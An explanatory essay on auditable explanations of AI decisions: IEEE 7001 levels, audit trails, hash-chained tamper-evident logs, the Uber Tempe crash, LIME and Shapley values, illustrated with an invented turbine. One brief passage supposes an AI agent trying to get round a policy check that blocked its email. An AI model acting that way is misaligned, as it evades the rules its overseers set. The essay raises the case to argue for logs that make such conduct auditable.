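# Auditable explanations of AI decisions, from design to disposal

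## What an auditable explanation is, and the stages it must cover

An auditable explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output, together with evidence that allows a competent outsider to check it. Such explanations are needed because many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so no programmer wrote down the rule by which they decide. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, present in 73. They add that each set has its own vague definition of transparency. It is also often unclear whether the duty to be transparent begins with the first design decision and whether it ends when someone switches the system off.

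The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements from a conference on beneficial AI that year, contain an early and influential wording of the demand for auditable explanations. Principle 7, on "failure transparency", reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Principle 8, on "judicial transparency", covers any autonomous system involved in judicial decisions and calls for "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". The restriction to courts probably reflects concerns at the time. The news site GeekWire connected principle 8 with the controversy over programs that advise judges on sentences. The best known of these is COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS and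 found systematic racial bias.

Principle 7 applies only once there is harm, and it doesn't say who may check the answer. Principle 8 does, but it covers only the courts. More than 5,700 people have signed the list, but Hibbard (2017) explained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that he would not, because principles 7 and 8 are "much too narrow". He argued that many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive, so the public can learn how these systems affect them only if everyone knows the systems' purpose and means. He answered the objection that secrecy keeps AI out of the wrong hands by citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a respectable company hid misconduct in trade-secret software.

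Hibbard's first point is a strong objection to principle 7, because an inquiry that begins only after known harm will miss harm that nobody noticed. His remedy goes further than the Volkswagen case requires, since an inspector with access to the engine software might have found the cheat even if nobody had published the code. A middle course would be to apply the wording of principle 8 to any consequential decision, not just judicial ones.

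### A turbine stops in the night

Suppose a turbine manufacturer buys a neural network, a model made of many simple numerical units. Training has adjusted the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, to fit past data. The network reads vibration and temperature from sensors on a bearing and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the bearing will fail. If the score reaches 0.5, the control system stops the turbine. Regulators would class the network's supplier as a provider, a party that develops or sells an AI system, and the power station that runs the turbine as a deployer, a party that uses an AI system under its own authority. The manufacturer is both the supplier's customer and the power station's provider.

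One night the score reaches 0.5 and the turbine stops. Nobody is hurt, but the power station loses some hours of output, and the crew does not know whether the bearing was about to fail or the network was wrong. Principle 8 does not apply, because no court is involved, and principle 7 applies only if lost output counts as harm. Several people still have good reason to want an explanation of the shutdown.

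### Disclosing, explaining, justifying, auditing

Someone who asks for that account may want any of four things, and it is easy to supply the wrong one.

Disclosure means telling people that a system exists, who built it, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives first place to the duty to tell people when AI is in use. For the turbine, disclosure might be a data sheet listing the sensors, the threshold and the error rates. The sheet is the same for every stop, so the crew cannot use it to find out why a particular one happened.

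The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how people built and governed a system, from outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular result. An outcome-based explanation can sound right and still be false. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), the Indian edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 5338, describes a famous example. A model had learned to recognise wolves in photographs, but it did this well only because all the wolf pictures were taken in winter and it was detecting snow. An explanation that mentioned ears and muzzles would have sounded plausible but lacked faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what really produced the output.

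An explanation of a decision may not justify it. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes explaining how a system arrived at a conclusion from explaining why its answer is "satisfactory to the recipient". If a loose sensor raised the vibration reading, "vibration was high" faithfully explains the stop, but the stop was still a mistake. If the bearing really was failing but the network had reacted to an irrelevant quirk of the temperature signal, the stop was right, but that quirk didn't justify it. The second case is more worrying for whoever has to decide whether to rely on the network next month, because nothing visible went wrong.

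Auditing means checking any of these claims against evidence. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance. A system can meet this definition without being transparent or explainable. Independence matters to them because outsiders tend not to believe a company's internal audits, whose results the company rarely publishes. The fixed standard matters as much, but principle 8 does not supply one. It calls for a "satisfactory" explanation without specifying who must be satisfied or by what test.

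Winfield and colleagues offer a definition of transparency as a whole that is easier to apply than most. They were describing the draft of what is now IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE that grades transparency in levels. Transparency there is the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. Honesty rules out the plausible story about ears and muzzles, relevance rules out the data sheet as an answer to "why last night?", and the condition on form rules out sending a list of weights to the control room. The definition does not provide for anyone to verify that the information is honest, so an audit is also needed.

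The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI divided transparency differently, into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication means that people know they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. Traceability means a record of the data and processes behind a decision, and in practice the rest depends on it. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. He also warns that the field has no agreed vocabulary. He uses "transparency" only for questions about how people designed, tested and governed a system, whereas in the Danish text it means how the system reached a conclusion. If a purchase contract promises transparency without defining it, the word could mean either.

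### Three reasons why nobody can see inside

A black box is a model or component whose inner workings are hidden from the person who must account for it. The simplest cause is secrecy. A supplier may deliver the network sealed and forbid inspection, and the OECD's position gives it some support, since it holds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. A contract, a regulator or a court can end this kind of secrecy.

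Lack of expertise is another cause, and full disclosure doesn't remove it. According to ISO/IEC 5338, AI's novelty is one of the features that set it apart from older software, and it means that organisations may lack the skills to build or use AI and may discount its risks out of enthusiasm. A turbine engineer who can diagnose a bearing by ear may not know how to interpret a file of model weights. Training helps, as does hiring someone already trained, which is presumably why the Asilomar AI Principles specify a "competent" authority.

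The third cause is the complexity of learned models, which neither access nor training removes. Mittelstadt describes trained models with millions of features in a web of dependent behaviours. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 5338, even when a person can read a model's parameters, it is typically very difficult to assess whether they are correct, because an automated process optimised the steps and they do not follow a human line of thought. Even the supplier's engineers, who can see every weight, may be unable to tell why the score passed 0.5 that night. All three causes can affect the same turbine, and a remedy for one does little for the others. Compelling the supplier to hand over the weights would end the secrecy, but the crew would understand the score little better than before.

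### From inception to retirement

Much of the evidence needed to explain that night dates from long before it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), vocabulary standard 22989, defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement, and divides an AI system's life cycle into eight stages. ISO/IEC 5338 describes the work in those stages. An auditor of the turbine would ask a different question at each stage.

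| Stage | What the people in charge do | The auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Weigh needs and risks, and decide whether to use AI at all | Why a learned model and not a fixed vibration limit, and who accepted the risk of wrong stops? |
| Design and development | Gather and prepare data, choose an algorithm, train the model | Which machines supplied the training data, and did any have this type of bearing? |
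| Verification and validation | Test the model against its specification and its purpose | At a threshold of 0.5, how many failing bearings did it miss and how many sound ones did it flag? |
| Deployment | Install the model, sometimes in another format than the one its developers used | Is the network in the control cabinet the one that passed the tests? |
| Operation and monitoring | Run the system and report incidents | What did the sensors register before the stop, and what were the scores? |
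| Continuous validation | Watch for drift, a change in the inputs or in the right answers | Had this turbine's readings moved away from the training data? |
| Re-evaluation | Decide whether to retrain, repair or roll back | Has anyone changed the network since that night, and does the old version still run? |
| Retirement | Dispose of the system and its data, subject to rules on retention | If a dispute begins after the turbine is scrap, what will be left to examine? |

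The stages can repeat and overlap, and different organisations can own them. For the turbine, the supplier probably holds the training records, the manufacturer the installation records and the power station the sensor logs, so an auditor with access to only one of these will have an incomplete account.

ISO/IEC 5338 requires an organisation to have an audit trail for any AI system related to safety. This is a time-stamped record from which someone can reconstruct a past decision and its circumstances, and it includes the origin of the data, the analysis of risks and the decisions taken. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the organisation stores each past decision with a reference to the model that made it and a trail showing how that model was developed, and records why the developers preferred it to the alternatives. The standard only recommends this practice for AI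 systems unrelated to safety. The requirement would presumably cover a network that halts a heavy rotating machine before it breaks.

Danish Standards recommends that the producer keep an audit log from the idea phase onward, naming whoever made each decision. It supplies checklists of questions for every phase except decommissioning, which it leaves out because the applicable law varies. It advises customers to write their own decommissioning checklist in the idea phase, before anything is built. That seems right, because a power station that first thinks about records when it scraps a turbine cannot get data that its supplier deleted years earlier.

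### Who wants to know what

The shift operator needs to know within minutes, in plain words, what the network reacted to and whether it is safe to restart. According to Winfield and colleagues, transparency for users should both build and calibrate their confidence in a system, so that they can begin to predict what it will do. An operator who could ask what score the network would give if the temperature fell by ten degrees would soon get a sense of when to believe it.

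The safety certifier works before the turbine runs and cares little about any single stop. At a minimum, the certifier wants a technical specification and documents that show how the manufacturer verified and validated the system, which Winfield and colleagues describe as checking whether it is right and whether it is the right system. A stricter certifier will want everything needed to repeat the tests, including the source code and, for a learned model, the composition and origin of the training data.

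If the restarted turbine destroys itself, an accident investigator, perhaps months later, will need to know the sequence of events before and during the accident and, ideally, what happened inside the network. Winfield and colleagues take aviation as their model and consider an equivalent of the flight data recorder essential in autonomous systems. Such a recorder captures only what its designers chose to capture, so the investigator depends on choices made at the design stage.

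The supplier also wants to know whether the fault lay in the network or in how others set it up or used it. Someone may have mounted a sensor badly, or run the turbine at speeds absent from the training data. To find out, the supplier needs the power station's logs, but it would rather not show its own training data in return. ISO/IEC 5338 advises suppliers to agree with their customers in advance on how to monitor a system whose performance may vary with live data, and how to analyse any shortfall.

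There are four main views of what would satisfy these people. Some want a complete audit trail from the first design decision to the night of the stop. Supporters of post-hoc explanation would keep the black box and use a separate method to work out what drove its output after it has decided. Critics of that approach would not install the network at all where much is at stake, and want an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Others think the network's reasons matter less than its behavior, and would trust it as far as it has been tested.

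## The case for a complete record from the first design decision

Supporters of a complete record hold that an account of a decision is whatever an outsider can reconstruct from documents and logs, without taking the maker's word for it. Record-keeping therefore has to begin while the system is still an idea. In 2017, Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed the best-known device for this approach, an "ethical black box" that robots would carry, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could see what happened.

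The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) lists what such a recorder should store: sensor data, internal status, decisions, the behaviour of both the system and its operator, and the effects, all with times and locations. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) goes further and calls for recording the successive internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part of its software that reasons about ethics, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is realistic if the governor works through explicit rules, because a reader can then interpret each state, but much less realistic if it is a neural network.

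### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 makes a recorder a graded requirement. The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe requires transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that anyone could achieve). Each defined level specifies a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent. Level 1 is generally what a well-designed system would already have had in 2021, while some of the upper levels depend on research that was still under way.

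The groups' scales are independent, so a good user manual does not raise a system's level for investigators. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A buyer therefore learns very little from being told only that a product complies. The draft standard describes such a statement as misleading and recommends giving the level for each group.

The investigators' scale is cumulative and shows the recorder growing in stages.

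| Level | What investigators get | What that means at the turbine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The crew's memories |
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during the accident | Video and sound from the turbine hall |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Vibration, temperature, the operator's commands, the signal that stops the machine |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions | An added line: "stop, risk of bearing failure" |
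| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well | Why the score reached 0.5 |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for viewing the log | A screen that replays the night second by second |

In 2021 there was no common format for robot logs, so most robots could not have reached level 3. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposed a draft format. The scale for lawyers deals with the company more than the machine. It starts with a certificate of quality management, then adds an ethical risk assessment, a system of ethical governance and, at level 4, complete audit trails for all three.

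A company can use the levels before designing a product, to specify what the product must provide, or afterwards, to assess what it provides. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented products.

| Group | Hospital vacuum cleaner: levels specified | Robot toy: levels assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | 2 |
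| Accident investigators | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |

The vacuum cleaner comes from nextVac, a company that makes cleaning robots for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals. The company talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, and writes down the transparency levels before it has a product specification. Level 3 for certifiers requires a simulation of the robot, and level 3 for investigators requires a data logger in the design. The company also records that it stops at level 3 because the robot will have only a few behaviours and will not learn.

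RoboTED is a teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. An ethical risk assessment found that it kept no log of events, which made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The toy scores level 2 for investigators on the assumption that its designers have since added a recorder. Without one, it would presumably have scored 0. Adding a recorder to a finished toy costs more than writing one into the specification.

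The turbine's network has even fewer behaviours than the vacuum cleaner, since it can only raise or lower a score. But it did learn, so the turbine manufacturer can use only half of nextVac's argument for stopping at level 3.

### Records from before the first shutdown

A recorder covers only the system's working life. For the earlier stages, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit, which employees carry out before launch. Outside auditors can often only feed a system inputs and study the outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can examine this material while the company can still abandon the product. VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap* lists the audit's five stages as scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and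 reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report.

Much of this comes from older industries. Aerospace engineers trace each requirement back to its source and forward to the design. They also use failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. For the turbine, the team might note that a loose vibration sensor could raise the reading and stop the turbine for no reason, so a second sensor should be fitted and the readings compared. US law requires medical device makers to document their design process, including reviews, tests and changes, and they keep the evidence in a design history file.

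Verma and colleagues warned that outsiders tend not to believe internal audits. Raji and colleagues reply that the documents can also serve external auditors, which is true if the company hands them over and has not edited them first. They also mention the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which happened in an industry whose traceability practices they recommend. Good records make it easier to find a bad decision, but someone still has to look for it and be free to act on it.

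Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier led the work on datasheets and model cards, the two best-known forms of AI documentation. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A model card describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests under different conditions. For the turbine, the datasheet would record how many real bearing failures the training data contained, and on which machines. The model card would list the missed failures and false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, preferably for each type of bearing and range of speeds.

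Both documents go out of date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls them static because they usually summarise a model at one release. Experiment-tracking software records later technical changes, but often omits who approved them and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording human decisions in the same time-stamped log as technical events. They define three kinds of entry for these decisions: approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that the tests are complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons and the scope. A program can then check that every deployment was approved beforehand.

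Suppose the turbine's threshold was originally 0.6 and someone lowered it to 0.5 after a bearing failed without warning. The score was just over 0.5, so that decision caused the stop as much as anything inside the network did. A model card from the original release would predate the change, but an approval entry would record it along with the name of the engineer who signed it.

Transparency has been uneven in practice. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of transparency, that of the system itself and that provided by a record of what developers decided, why and by whom. The researchers interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All five companies wanted their own developers to be able to see how their systems worked, but only three had clearly acted on this. The sample is very small and dates from 2019,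 but the finding fits the complaint of Ojewale and colleagues that the facts investigators need are still scattered across configuration files, trackers and email threads.

### A log entry for the night of the stop

With invented values, the turbine's log of the shutdown might look like this.

| Field | Content | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:06, from the plant's master clock | The order of events across several logs |
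| Inputs | Vibration 6.8 mm/s, temperature 81 °C, both sensors reporting normal status, with the previous ten minutes attached | Whether a reading jumped, as it might with a loose sensor |
| Model version | 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Whether this is the network that passed the tests |
| Threshold | 0.5, with a link to the approval | Who chose it, and on what grounds |
| Output | Score 0.53 | Whether the same network gives 0.53 again on the same inputs |
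| System action | Stop command sent | Whether the machine responded correctly |
| Human action (later entries) | 02:16, operator acknowledges the alarm; 05:40, supervisor orders a restart, bearing not inspected | Whether the crew followed the rules |

The strongest check is on the output. An outsider who has the inputs and the exact version of the network can run it again, and if the score isn't 0.53, either the log or the model file is wrong. The log should also contain the scores from quiet nights, because without them nobody could investigate the opposite mistake, a bearing that failed while the score stayed low.

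Designers have to choose the record's fields in advance, and recent work on AI agents offers a way to choose them. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using other software. Its failures often lie in the sequence of steps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends an email after reading customer records. If the log omits that a policy check blocked the first version and that a person approved the second, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or tried to get round them.

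According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor must be able to say what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that if a rule depends on a piece of information and none of the relevant entries has a field for it, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events it contains. Suppose the power station forbids a restart after a bearing alarm until someone has inspected the bearing. Without a field for inspections, a year of vibration readings cannot show whether the supervisor broke that rule at 05:40. It is therefore sensible to design a log by starting from the rules and the likely disputes and working back to the fields. A log is then complete if it contains enough information to answer the questions they raise, which is more achievable than recording everything.

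### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

A log is poor evidence if its owner can rewrite it. If the restarted turbine had broken down, someone at the power station might have wanted to change "bearing not inspected" to "bearing inspected".

The usual protection is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The slightest change to the text produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same one is practically impossible. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote, each entry's fingerprint covers the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

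hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word instead.

Suppose the restart entry has a fingerprint that begins 7f3a. The next entry, a routine sensor reading, stores that fingerprint as its link to the restart entry. If someone alters the restart entry, an auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets a value, perhaps c210, that does not match the stored link. The forger can replace the link, but that changes the sensor reading's fingerprint and breaks the next entry's link, and so on to the end of the log.

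A forger who controls the whole file can alter an entry and recalculate every hash from there to the end. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this risk by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. With a hash chain alone, their checker caught edits at nine of ten positions, missing only the edit to the last entry because no later entry pointed to it. Sealing every batch of 100 entries with a joint fingerprint allowed the checker to catch that edit too. But when they wrote a second, internally consistent history, they could detect it only by comparing it with a fingerprint stored where the log's owner could not change it.

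They stored theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. The system added about 48 millionths of a second to each event. They concede that parties who already agree on a neutral timestamping service may do better to use it. The power station, the manufacturer and the network's supplier all know one another, so sending each of them the latest fingerprint every hour would probably be enough.

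None of this ensures that the log is accurate or complete. A false reading from a loose sensor enters the chain just as a correct one does. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. If a technician stops or restarts the turbine through a switch that bypasses the recorder, the log will omit the action and still pass every check.

### What investigators reconstructed

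At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to work out what its software had detected. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events.

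| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
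| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

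The software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the collision, and the log and the design together explain how it lost that time. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, they had also made the software wait one second before braking in an emergency, and it would not brake hard if doing so could only lessen the impact.

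Other records mattered just as much. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and that she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture behind several contributing factors. A recorder that stored only the software's decisions would have missed the probable cause. Uber's managers said they had spot-checked such videos, but they had kept notes only when they found a violation, so nobody could verify how often they had looked.

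The investigators relied on Uber for the data and a playback of it. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result is useful, but Uber was testing its own fix.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident, so the investigators' findings could be checked against what had happened, which was impossible in Tempe. In February 2024 volunteers acted out a warehouse accident in which a worker wore a powered exoskeleton, and a recorder stored 12 values a second. Two investigators who did not know the script then interviewed the participants and read the log. Every value had dropped to zero when the worker fell, and from this they correctly concluded that the suit had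 lost power. They were less sure whether he had pushed a colleague in an earlier scuffle. The log showed no arm movements by the suit, but because of a fault that day it held no data from the muscle sensors. This was a single staged event run by people who favour recorders, though they did report the missing data.

### Does a log explain why?

The main objection to this view is that a log shows what happened but not why. Ojewale and colleagues agree that audit trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In Tempe, the engineers could explain much of what happened because people had written the rules about tracking and braking. Even there, the timeline doesn't explain why the classification kept switching between a vehicle and an unknown object.

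Level 4 of IEEE 7001 would require the turbine's log to contain the reason for the stop. The manufacturer could enter "score 0.53 exceeded threshold 0.5", which is true and explains why the control system acted, but not why the network produced 0.53. The recorder could also store every intermediate value inside the network, but that complete record would be almost unreadable. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the resulting behaviour, and they leave the question open. They also report a worry among the drafters that an automatically generated interpretation could introduce errors into the record. If it did, a plausible sentence in the "reason" field might mislead an investigator more than a blank field would.

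Agents built on language models seem to avoid this problem, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers log this text, including the plans that an agent rejected, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also lists it among the data to store. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their recorder and store the action that the model proposed, because written reasoning varies between models and versions, may expose private or proprietary information, and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging by customers. The case for keeping it seems stronger for an investigator, provided that the log labels it as the model's output and not as the established cause. This choice does not apply to the turbine's network, which writes no such text.

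Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing a learning system is worthwhile even if it scores badly, because the assessment shows where the system falls short. A manufacturer that claims level 3 and explains why it cannot reach level 4 at least gives the certifier accurate information. Level 3 would also answer many of the crew's questions from that night. The log could reveal a loose sensor, a wrong version of the network, an altered threshold or readings unlike any in the training data. If the log shows none of these problems and the bearing is sound, the crew will know that the network made a mistake, but they will not be able to learn why from the record.

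## The case for explaining a black box after it has decided

Supporters of post-hoc explanation think the crew can learn more about the network's mistake without interpreting its weights. They usually feed the network altered readings and infer what drove the decision from how the score changes. This requires the readings from that night and a working copy of the network, both of which a good record would preserve.

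### Why keep the explanation separate from the model

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for explanation methods that work with any model. They argue that keeping a model small enough to read severely limits it in tasks such as judging the mood of a sentence, where the vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules. If a separate method supplies the explanation, engineers can choose whichever model is most accurate and replace it more easily later. If the turbine's supplier delivers a different type of network next year, the operators can keep reading the same kind of chart, and the manufacturer can compare the two networks in the same terms before it switches. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some fields may need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there.

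One model can also have several explanations, each suited to a different reader. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were too many for the user, and another in which someone patiently analysed 29,050 rules. The shift operator could get a single sentence, while the supplier's engineers could get a full table computed from the same network.

British guidance takes a similar line. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that staff, the people affected and auditors may need different levels of detail. It lists six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. Post-hoc methods mainly supply the reasons, so most of the rest has to come from records and tests. A companion guide, *Part 2*, from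 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, shows organisations how to use supplementary tools to extract explanations from black-box systems. The ICO evidently accepts such systems in principle, though it also tells organisations to ask whether their tools give accurate information about the model's logic.

Explaining a decision afterwards also lets the supplier keep the network's weights and training data secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people can understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without knowing the algorithm's internal logic. The turbine manufacturer would need only a way to send readings to the supplier's network and get scores back.

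### LIME: a simple model near one decision

A surrogate model is an interpretable model built to reproduce the outputs of a black box. A surrogate for the whole black box would probably be either unreadable or wrong. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which builds a surrogate that has to be right only near a single decision. In the same way, a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve.

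LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. It then looks for the simple model that fits these results best:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, x is the input, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, usually linear ones. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses. L is the error of the surrogate:

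L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Each copy has weight πₓ(z), and z′ is its simplified form, often a list of which features are present or absent.

Suppose the turbine stops again some weeks later, with a score of 0.80 and both readings high. An engineer runs the network on all four combinations of high and normal readings and fits a linear surrogate, giving the real case a weight of 1 and halving the weight for each reading that differs from it.

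| Vibration | Temperature | Network's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.80 | 1 | 0.77 |
| High | Normal | 0.40 | ½ | 0.47 |
| Normal | High | 0.20 | ½ | 0.27 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 | ¼ | −0.03 |

The surrogate is g = −0.03 + 0.50v + 0.30t, where v (vibration) and t (temperature) are 1 for a high reading and 0 for a normal one. It gives vibration more weight than temperature. It is nearly right for the real case and least accurate for the most distant one, where it gives a negative risk.

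Halving the weights was an arbitrary choice. Equal weights would have given 0.45 for vibration and 0.25 for temperature, and a much steeper fall would have moved the two figures towards 0.60 and 0.40. A linear surrogate also cannot show that the two readings reinforce each other. In the table, high vibration alone adds 0.30 to the score and high temperature alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. Ribeiro and colleagues show the same effect in the sentence "This is not bad." LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination made the network's prediction positive.

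Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a black box may have no faithful linear explanation if it behaves irregularly even close to the decision. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result. When there are more inputs than the turbine has, LIME also has to rely on a random sample of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting these surrogates.

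Even so, LIME has exposed faults that ordinary tests missed. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted forum posts into Christianity and atheism and was right 94% of the time in testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time.

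The wolf classifier that detected snow comes from the same work. The researchers deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students answered the same questions twice, so some may have looked harder the second time. Snow in a picture is also much easier to recognise as irrelevant than a quirk in a temperature signal.

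### Shapley values: sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among players who contributed jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, a method of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

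F is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out i. f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is what i adds to that group's score. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In practice, one starts from normal readings, replaces them with the real ones one at a time in every order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

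With two readings there are only two orders.

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Temperature first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 0.70, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and the LIME surrogate lacked it, since its parts added up to 0.77. Lundberg and Lee also require that a missing input get no share, and that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. They prove that among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three properties. They also show that LIME produces these values if a particular formula replaces its rule-of-thumb weights.

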